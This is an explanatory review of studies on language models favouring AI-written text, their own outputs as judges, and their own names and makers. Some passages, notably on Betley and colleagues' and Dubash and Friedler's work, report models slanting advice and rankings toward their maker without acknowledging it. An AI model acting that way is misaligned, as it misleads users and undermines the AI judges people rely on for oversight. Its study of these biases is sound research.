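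bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

GPT-4o had a bias of 82 points, which means that it would pick its own summary 91 percent of the time when the two summaries had equal scores on those features. The bias ranged from 67 to 82 points for the larger models. Among the smaller models, it was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B, while Llama 3.2 1B showed no preference for its own text.

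Features such as word counts and pronouns are rough substitutes for quality, so the regression may have missed some of what makes a summary good. The second check avoids this problem by using human judgments. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing their source. Three people compared human summaries with those of each of three models, judging 30 pairs each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when the judges had preferred the human-written ones. The sample is small, but the result supports the same conclusion as the product descriptions.

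The preference also persisted when the models only polished the existing summary, which is closer to the way many applicants use them. It was generally weaker, but still exceeded 90 points for some models.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five applicants, each with a human-written and an AI-written summary, and the model chose four of the ten CVs. Xu and colleagues report that the AI versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Elsewhere they use "percent more likely" for differences in percentage points, so the relative increase could be larger than 23 to 60 percent. A real pool would not contain each applicant twice and would include text from many models, so the simulation shows that the bias can affect a shortlist but does not predict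 how many jobs would go to different applicants.

Two simple measures reduced the bias. One was to instruct the model to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the CV. The other was to take a majority vote with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table gives the bias in percentage points after controlling for quality.

| Model | No measure | Instruction | Majority vote |
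|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Xu and colleagues chose both measures because they suspect that models recognise their own text. The results do not test that idea very well, because both measures could reduce the bias even if models do not recognise their own text. The instruction also told the models to concentrate on content, which could reduce the influence of style. The vote would help too, since adding two voters who chose at random would cut a bias of 82 points to 41.

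### Search systems

A preference for AI text can also affect which documents people find. Many search systems use dense retrieval, in which a network turns the question and every passage into vectors, and the system ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. Earlier researchers found that such systems rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, studied when this bias appears during training.

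They used two collections, one for checking scientific claims and one of general questions. Each contained human-written passages and rewrites of them by Meta's Llama 2. Developers usually train a search system in two stages, first on text without marked answers and then on questions paired with passages that answer them, often from a large public collection called MS MARCO. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the top result was the human version of a correct passage, and the percentage for which it was the AI version.

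| System and collection | First stage, human | First stage, AI | Second stage, human | Second stage, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, scientific claims | 27.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| Contriever, general questions | 23.5 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, scientific claims | 5.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 32.7 |
| E5, general questions | 33.2 | 19.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

After the first training stage, Contriever favoured human text in both collections, while E5 favoured AI text in one and human text in the other. After the second stage, both favoured AI text in both collections. Contriever's second stage used only MS MARCO, and E5's used a mixture that included it. When Xion and Nejdl trained E5 on MS MARCO alone, it also leaned towards AI text, but it became much worse at finding the right passage for general questions, so this result is weaker evidence.

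Training on smaller collections about the same subjects as the tests shifted the systems' preferences inconsistently, unless the training passages were AI-written, in which case the systems strongly favoured AI text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the preference for AI text comes from training and is not built into this kind of search. MS MARCO dates from 2016, before AI-written text was common, so the systems cannot have learned from it that AI text is better. They may have learned to look for some feature of good answers that is more common in AI text.

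### Better writing or familiar wording

Better writing may explain some of these results, but not all of them, because models chose the AI-written product descriptions even though people preferred the human-written ones. *LLM-REVal* (2025), in which models reviewed scientific papers, reports that human-written papers scored 5.69 on average, and 5.94 after 40 percent polishing by a model, which changed the phrasing but kept the content. The polished papers may have been easier to read, or the reviewing models may have rewarded a style they favour. The AI-written papers in that study were shorter than the human-written ones, so a general preference for long texts cannot explain why they scored well.

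Another explanation is that AI text is more predictable and that models treat predictable text as good text. Xion and Nejdl tested this by using the trained search systems to measure how predictable each passage was. Predictability matched relevance barely better than chance, so it is a poor explanation for search. Chat models that recommend products work differently, so the result does not rule out this explanation for them.

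Other evidence also points to style as a reason models favour their own writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of requirements for a story instead of finished prose. Without stylistic cues or author names, the models no longer favoured their own work.

### When the author is named

If models chose AI-written text because they recognised that an AI wrote it and approved, labelling a text as AI-written should make them choose it more often. Haverals and Martin (2025) tested the effect of such labels in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which version better matched the intended style, with no labels, correct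 labels or swapped labels. The table shows the percentage of the time they chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| Correct | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Swapped | 61.5 | 64.1 |

Both models and people chose a text more often when it was labeled as human-written, but the labels shifted the models' choices by 34 points and people's by 14. The effect was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it. One exercise required avoiding the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose that version in 29 percent of runs when it was labeled as GPT-4's and in 64 percent when it was labeled as a person's.

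Choices between labeled texts are the closest these studies come to a direct measure, because the labels make the subject obvious, although the question is still about style. The result is the opposite of the one for choices between products. However, the two experiments used different texts, and without labels the models had no preference between Queneau and GPT-4. In another experiment, fourteen models judged each other's versions and chose the AI text 54.5 percent of the time without labels and 39.9 percent with correct labels. Preferences with and without labels therefore differed for the same texts, but the preference for AI text without labels was slight.

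The effect of labels may be smaller in current models. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three of them rate four of his own texts from 0 to 10, changing only the file name, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Compared with no label or a person's name, an AI label lowered the average rating by 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These small effects varied by text, ranging from −0.15 to +0.23 for Claude. The difference from Haverals and Martin's results may come from the format as well as from newer models, because Popov's models rated one text at a time, while Haverals and Martin's chose between two.

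The older results are also unlikely to come from models recognizing AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that GPT-4o could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet GPT-4o had the strongest preference for its own CV summaries after the controls for quality. It could still have responded to features of AI style that it could not identify when asked.

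By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2, a current model, identified the author correctly 94 percent of the time in the same test, about as often as programs built for the purpose. Removing the label doesn't hide the author from such a model, so a test without labels may measure its response to AI authorship as well as to style.

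## Models as judges of their own outputs

A model that favours AI-written text in general may favour its own text most of all. This matters when models act as judges, because the answers they grade often include their own.

Developers use models as judges because there are too many answers for people to read. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Judges' verdicts help decide leaderboard rankings, and some developers also train new models to write the answers a judge prefers. If a judge favours its own text, its leaderboard score will be too high, and models trained on its verdicts may start to write like it.

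A model acting as a judge usually receives a question and two anonymous answers, and judges which is better. Its verdicts indirectly measure own-output preference, the tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text by others. This is hard to measure because it requires knowing which texts are equally good. A strong model should often choose its own answer because it is often better.

### Recognising one's own text

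Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, choose the better of two summaries and, in a separate prompt, identify their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

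The study had no human ratings of the summaries, but two models' choices can reveal a bias without them. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 picks its own over GPT-4's 45 percent of the time. These rates add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one of the models overrates its own work. The actual totals in the study also exceeded 100 percent.

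Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to recognize their own work. The models' accuracy rose above 90 percent, and their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with it. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. The swap had no clear effect for the other set or for Llama 2.

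These experiments show that training a model to recognise its own text can make it favour that text, but not that recognition explains the preference in models without such training. Reversing the order of the summaries also changed GPT-4's choice 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5's 58 percent and Llama 2's 89 percent.

Later studies found little sign that models recognise their own text. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues had ten models write "security questions" whose answers should reveal which model wrote them. Each model answered the questions, then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. None did so consistently, and they tended to pick the stronger model's answer. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's in 88 percent of pairs, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's in only 30 percent. The pattern hardly changed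 when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, texts written by the same ten models and asked them which model wrote each one. The models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. With 500-word texts, 97.7 percent of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of the texts. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out in its reasoning because GPT-5 "isn't released yet".

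That mistake probably comes from training text that predates GPT-5's release. It also shows a weakness of the test, since naming the author requires knowledge about AI companies as well as familiarity with a style. A model could respond to its own style without being able to name the author, as GPT-4o may have done when it favoured its own CV summaries.

### Predictable wording

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that models may prefer their own outputs without needing to recognise them. Models may favour predictable, low-perplexity text, and their own text is usually predictable to them.

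They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and had eight of the models judge pairs that included their own answers. Their measure compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94.5 percent) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs (42.5 percent) where they preferred the other answer. This difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight models, three of which had negative scores. In one pair, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

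This measure can be large even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people vote for the worse answer 10 percent of the time. People will then prefer GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs, and it will be better in 81 of them. They will prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, and it will be better in only 9. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with people 99 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second, for a bias score of 0.49. GPT-4's score of 0.52 is therefore weak evidence that it favours its own answers.

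There is better evidence for the explanation that models favour their own answers because they find the wording more predictable. Wataoka and colleagues measured this predictability, using perplexity, for six openly available models. Most favoured the more predictable answer, four of them more strongly than people did. In four of the six, the tendency was about as strong when neither answer was the judge's own. They could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score, so the explanation remains untested on that model.

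### Whether the favoured answer is better

If a judge prefers its own answers partly for their style, putting both answers into the same style should weaken that preference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) tested this by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair. It measured own-output preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which a group of outside models chose that answer. In the base model Llama 3.1 8B, an "attractive" style lowered the preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. In Qwen2.5 7B, a humorous style lowered it from 8.4 to 5.9. Style seems to explain part of the preference.

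The same study found that larger models favoured their own answers less, but this may only show that small models are poor judges. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win 8 percent of the time, its self-preference score will be 42 points, the difference between the two rates, even though it has no preference for its own answers. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 41.7.

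When questions have a correct answer, a model's judgments can be checked without outside judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, using pairs in which only one answer was right. Strong models mostly favoured their own answers because those were correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86 percent of the time.

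A model that chooses its own inferior answer over a better one may be biased towards its own work, or it may be bad at judging answers to a problem it got wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, its mistake isn't due to authorship. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one, and how many percentage points higher this was than for another model's inferior answer.

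| Judge | Task | Own inferior answer | Difference from another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49 | −18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 39 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21 | −4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual knowledge | 65 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Factual knowledge | 54 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Factual knowledge | 62 | 19 |

On average, about 90 percent of the apparent own-output preference disappeared, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The test on news summaries is especially relevant because it repeats the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, although each result comes from only 59 to 173 pairs.

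Some preference remained, mainly in larger models. One possible cause is that a model repeats the error that led to its wrong answer, and so agrees with itself. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they compared only answers with the same error, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Yang and colleagues compared only answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were at most 0.25 apart. Twenty other models judged each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest preference for its own answers, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest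 preference against its own, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero.

The subtraction removes the effect of inconsistent choices, but not the effect of a preference for a style. A judge that prefers short answers would still appear to favour itself if it writes short answers, and to disfavour itself if it writes long ones. Differences in taste could therefore produce both positive and negative results even if no model recognises its own text.

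### Telling a judge which text is its own

Chae and colleagues had ten judges score sets of story requirements instead of prose. They also tested the effect of telling a judge that a text was its own. They paired sets that the judge had scored similarly when they were unlabelled, then labelled each set "your own selection" or "another language model". Every set appeared with both labels, so half the labels were false.

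Sets labeled "your own selection" scored an average of 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than sets labeled "another language model", regardless of who had actually made the selection. The true author had no significant effect on scores. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. Compared with their scores for unlabeled sets, six of them scored sets higher when they were labeled as the judge's own and lower when they were labeled as another model's.

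This test uses labels, so it is closer to a direct measure than blind judging is. The judges favoured their own selections when they saw labels, but did not reliably do so without them. With social groups the pattern is usually the reverse, and the preference appears only when the test hides its subject.

The effect was smaller and less uniform with full research proposals. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The result still matters for systems in which a model reviews and improves its own draft, because the prompt often tells the model that it wrote the draft.

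### Five writers and five judges

In Laurito and colleagues' study of product, paper and film descriptions, the five models that chose between human and AI descriptions had also written the AI ones. Żatuchin re-analysed the study in October 2026 to test whether each model favoured its own descriptions more than the other models did.

For each kind of item, the results form a grid with five rows for the writers and five columns for the judges. Each cell holds the share of choices that went to the AI description over the human one. On the diagonal, a model is judging its own text. Żatuchin fitted an additive model, in which separate effects add up to the value in each cell:

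yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how attractive writer i's text is to all judges, bⱼ is how strongly judge j leans towards AI text in general, and eᵢⱼ is what remains unexplained. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for a model's own text.

Every writer and every judge appears once on the diagonal and four times off it, so the estimate of γ is the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty. If GPT-4 wrote so well that every judge chose its text 20 points more often, one of the five diagonal cells and four of the other twenty would each rise by 20 points. Both averages would then rise by 4 points, and the estimate of γ would not change.

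For products, the diagonal averaged 0.788 and the other cells 0.775, so γ was 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The table gives the results for all items in percentage points.

| Items | Own text | Other models' text | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8 | 77.5 | 1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Papers | 60.5 | 61.5 | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 67.4 | 62.0 | 5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
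| All three | | | 1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

Żatuchin tested how easily chance could produce the combined difference of 1.9 points by reassigning which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments gave a difference at least as large as the observed one.

The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points across the three grids, but it could easily have missed one below about 3 points. Models and people differed by far more than 5 points on GPT-4's product descriptions. In these data, the models share a strong preference for AI-written text, and any additional preference for their own text is small.

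Żatuchin, who runs Rankfor.AI, declares a business interest in the question. Rankfor.AI sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and if models share one taste, a company could write one text to appeal to all of them. But the counts come from Laurito and colleagues' public data, so anyone can repeat the subtraction. A more important limit is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

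### Related models

The strongest recent evidence that models prefer their own outputs comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymized answers to each question. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it.

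All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt hardly changed the average, and showing the models' names lowered it by only 0.09.

Part of this is a preference for answers from the same company. Judges ranked the two answers from their own company an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. Let a be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than judges from other companies do, and s the same figure for the answer of the company's other model. The two averages then give

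a − s/7 = 1.22 and (a + s)/2 = 1.27

because the company's other model is one of the seven other judges. Solving these gives about 1.4 for a and 1.2 for s. On this rough calculation, a judge favoured its sibling's answers almost as much as its own. Ansari and colleagues themselves say that separating the two properly would take more models from each company.

Other studies have found smaller effects of the same kind. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges that never scored their own answers, and Żatuchin reports that they favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Żatuchin also cites a clinical study that found differences of 6.6 and 11.5 points within the GPT and Gemma families. Laurito and colleagues' data show no such effect between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but one pair of models is not enough to rule it out.

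Similar training may reduce a model's preference for its own outputs. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, own-output preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points in one model and from 2.1 to 1.1 in the other. Models that learn from the same examples may come to write alike and prefer the same qualities in an answer.

The medical results show that current models can substantially prefer their own outputs, whereas most of the other controlled tests found small effects whose direction varied by model. Because the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, the results do not establish that the judges were wrong about their own answers. Either way, barring a model from judging its own answers is not enough if another model from the same company replaces it. A panel of models from several companies would reduce that bias, but the models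 would still share the general preference for AI-written text, which only a comparison with human judges can reveal.

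## A model's associations with its own name, its maker and AI

A model may prefer its own answers only because of their style. A test that uses only names rules out this explanation, so it can show whether a model favours itself apart from anything it has written. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments of this kind on eight models, with about 41,000 queries in total. Most of the experiments used the word-association test.

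### Good words, bad words and model names

Researchers asked GPT-4o to pair each of sixteen words with either "GPT" or "Gemini" and told it not to answer randomly. In the published answer, GPT-4o paired "GPT" with pleasant, wonderful, success, joy, peace, smart, love and good, and "Gemini" with failure, dumb, hate, unpleasant, war, terrible, agony and bad. It wrote that it had based its choices partly on "general perceived brand persona". A complete split like this was the most common answer whenever a model could identify itself.

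The score is the share of words paired in the model's favour, meaning good words with its own name and bad words with the rival. A score of 1 is a complete split like the one above, and 0.5 means no preference. The table shows the average scores in four situations. The Gemini model was 2.5 Flash on the website and 2.0 Flash in the other tests.

| Model and rival | Public website | Programming interface, no identity given | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
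|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Gemini, GPT | 0.93 | not tested | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini, Claude | 0.87 | not tested | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT | 0.97 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini | 0.93 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On the public websites, all three models strongly favoured themselves. Claude sometimes wrote its own name after all sixteen words, explaining that it did not want to attach bad words to a competitor. The researchers excluded these answers. Including them lowers Claude's scores to 0.93 against GPT and 0.86 against Gemini, which are still high.

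### Telling a model who it is

GPT-4o's preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues repeated the test through OpenAI's API, which software uses to send prompts to a model. On the website, GPT-4o's system prompt apparently begins with a statement that it is ChatGPT, a model trained by OpenAI, but the API adds no such statement. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0, whereas on the website it corrected them.

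They then added one sentence to the system prompt, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and the preference came back. When the sentence said that GPT-4o was Gemini or Claude, it gave almost all the good words to that model. Gemini 2.0 Flash switched to Claude when told it was Claude, but showed almost no preference when told it was ChatGPT. Four openly available models, from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, also favoured themselves when told who they were. When told they were a rival, three of them reversed their preference, while DeepSeek's only shrank, from 0.96 to 0.61.

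GPT-4o's individual answers were not neutral, even though its scores of 0.51 and 0.53 were close to neutral. In the comparison with Claude, it favoured GPT in 120 of 240 runs, Claude in 118 and neither in 2. The scores were also spread almost as widely as a scale from 0 to 1 allows, which means that in most runs GPT-4o sorted the words almost entirely in favour of one name. After giving a good word to one name, it probably sorted the rest to match. If so, the sentence about its identity only had to influence the first choice, and even a score of 0.94 could come from a weak preference.

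### Companies, chief executives and decisions

Lehr and colleagues next replaced the models' names with those of their makers and the makers' chief executives. The scores below show how much the models favoured the company or executive connected with their true identity.

| Model | Comparison | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 0.98 | 0.10 |
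| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | Sam Altman over Dario Amodei | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sundar Pichai over Sam Altman | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sundar Pichai over Dario Amodei | 0.97 | 0.96 |

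Preferences between companies followed the assigned identity much as preferences between models did, but preferences between executives depended more on the individual. Both models favoured Pichai, who runs Google, even when GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues attribute this to how well known the three executives are, but what people write about them could matter as much.

The researchers also tested whether the preference affects advice. In one scenario, a marketing firm asked the model to assess a job candidate who thought one model would revolutionise life on Earth and a rival was overrated. In the other two, a software firm was considering a security product and a hospital a medical chatbot. Each product was built on one model and advertised as better than a rival's. The model answered three or four questions on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied which model the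 text praised and which model the system prompt named.

The ratings significantly favoured the candidate or product aligned with the assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The difference was under a quarter of a point in 18 of the 24, and a difference that small matters only when two candidates are nearly equal. For example, when told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave Jordan 5.17 for praising GPT over Gemini and 4.98 for praising Gemini over GPT.

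All four exceptions came from Gemini when it was told its true identity, as it normally would be when a company deploys it. The researchers also estimated the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the aligned option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option. The averages of their estimates over the six comparisons in each condition are below.

| Model | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
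|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 71% |

Under its own name, Gemini slightly favoured candidates who praised it but rated medical chatbots built on rival models slightly safer. The overall figure of 20 out of 24 therefore overstates how often it would favour itself in ordinary use.

### Whether the model is playing a role

A model told "You are ChatGPT" could speak well of ChatGPT because it is playing that character, without having any preference of its own. Lehr and colleagues believe instead that models associate "me" with "good" before they have an identity, and that the association then extends to whatever identity the prompt gives them. They offer four kinds of evidence, not all of which are relevant to the role-playing explanation.

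In the negation experiments, the system prompt told the model what it was not, for example "You are not ChatGPT". GPT-4o's score for GPT was between 0.42 and 0.50 in three versions of the prompt. The score should have risen if seeing a name were enough to create a preference, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o's preference depends on more than seeing the name. But a model that was only playing the role of ChatGPT would also stop if told it was not ChatGPT. Gemini favoured its own name over GPT by 0.71 to 0.87 in every version, including those that told it it was not Gemini. It seems to favour the name whether or not it takes the name to be its own.

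The researchers also invented a model called Kingo, made by a fictional company, Ramp AI. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Kingo with a score of 0.92. When it was told it was Kingo, the score for GPT fell to 0.001. The training text can't contain praise of Kingo, so this preference must come from the prompt. But a model can play an invented character as easily as a real one, so both explanations predict this result.

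Adding an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score for itself over Gemini only from 0.94 to 0.84, and did not change Gemini's score. In the advice scenarios with Claude as the rival, the models rated the aligned option higher in 65 percent of matchups with the instruction and 66 percent without it. Lehr and colleagues think that a role-playing model would stop favouring itself if given this instruction.

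This result does not rule out role-play, because the prompt still told the model that it was ChatGPT, and a model could play a ChatGPT that tries to be fair and fails. The word task also has no neutral option. GPT-4o refused it 65 of 480 times with this instruction and 91 times with a milder one, and the averages leave out those refusals. Instructions to be fair have also failed to remove biases that nobody attributes to role-play, such as those in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. The result shows that a simple instruction is a poor remedy, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

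The pronoun experiments answer the objection best because some of them assigned the models no role. The models paired good and bad words with "I", "me" and "myself" or with "they", "not me" and "other". Without a system prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.999 in favour of the "I" words and Gemini scored 0.78. A second version, with words such as "we" and "them", gave similar results.

However, the experiments do not show that "me" refers to the model. The user writes the prompt, so a model might take "me" to mean the user and pair it with compliments out of politeness. It may also have learned the pattern from human writing, where people tend to speak well of themselves and their groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's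 group, although they had not been trained to act as an assistant with a name. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the association may begin with language learned before assistant training.

A clearer test would compare "You are Kingo" with "Pretend to be Kingo". If the scores were the same, the word-association test could not distinguish an adopted identity from an acted one. Either way, people who use ChatGPT or Gemini would encounter the preference, because the instructions in these products state the model's identity.

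### What newer models do for their makers

The reasoning models that Lehr and colleagues questioned, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, usually correctly named their own model family even without a system prompt. Researchers can therefore test newer models for bias towards their makers without telling the models their identity.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, which the researchers varied among six. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

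A model might reasonably read this as asking whether the named company is a good investment. The researchers therefore also asked how likely any company was to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level ability across all tasks) using language models. In that prompt, the company appeared only as a tag in a sceptical tweet that the user quoted, and the results were similar.

In another test, a user with an interesting job was offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked at Anthropic.

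Claude often acknowledged a conflict of interest in the bubble question, with remarks such as "I work for Anthropic", but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. In the tweet question, its reasoning usually did not mention bias. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

They also had coding agents grade texts written by one model but labelled with different models' names. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, gave higher scores to texts labelled Claude 3 Opus than to texts labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex favoured the texts labelled GPT-4o in one of two sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so such instructions work better in some settings than Lehr and colleagues' results suggest.

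Models also show some favouritism when asked directly to rank themselves against rivals. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend AI models for coding, mathematics and other uses. On average, the models ranked their own companies' products 0.2 places higher than benchmark scores justified, equivalent to one place higher in one ranking out of five. OpenAI's models favoured their own company's products most, although GPT models showed no bias on the question about the bubble. This is weak evidence that models' direct and indirect preferences differ, because the two studies asked such different things, but it shows that a neutral result on one indirect test does not rule out self-promotion on a direct one.

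### Humans, algorithms and the field of AI

A model could also favour AI in general. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared eight models' stated trust in algorithms with how they bet on them. In mid-2024, the models rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. Describing the algorithm as an "LLM agent", a system like the models themselves, lowered their trust in it further.

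For six tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions each from a human and an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on the better predictor. One predictor was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The algorithm was the better one in half of the trials, so a model that went by the record would choose it half the time. The models chose it about 70 percent of the time for predicting students' performance and repeat offending. They did not favor either predictor when both were algorithms with neutral names, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the preference.

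Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. The average difference in stated trust was close to zero, and the models bet on the better predictor more accurately. Their bets still slightly favored the algorithm, but this preference was only borderline significant. The original dissociation therefore describes the models of 2024 better than later ones.

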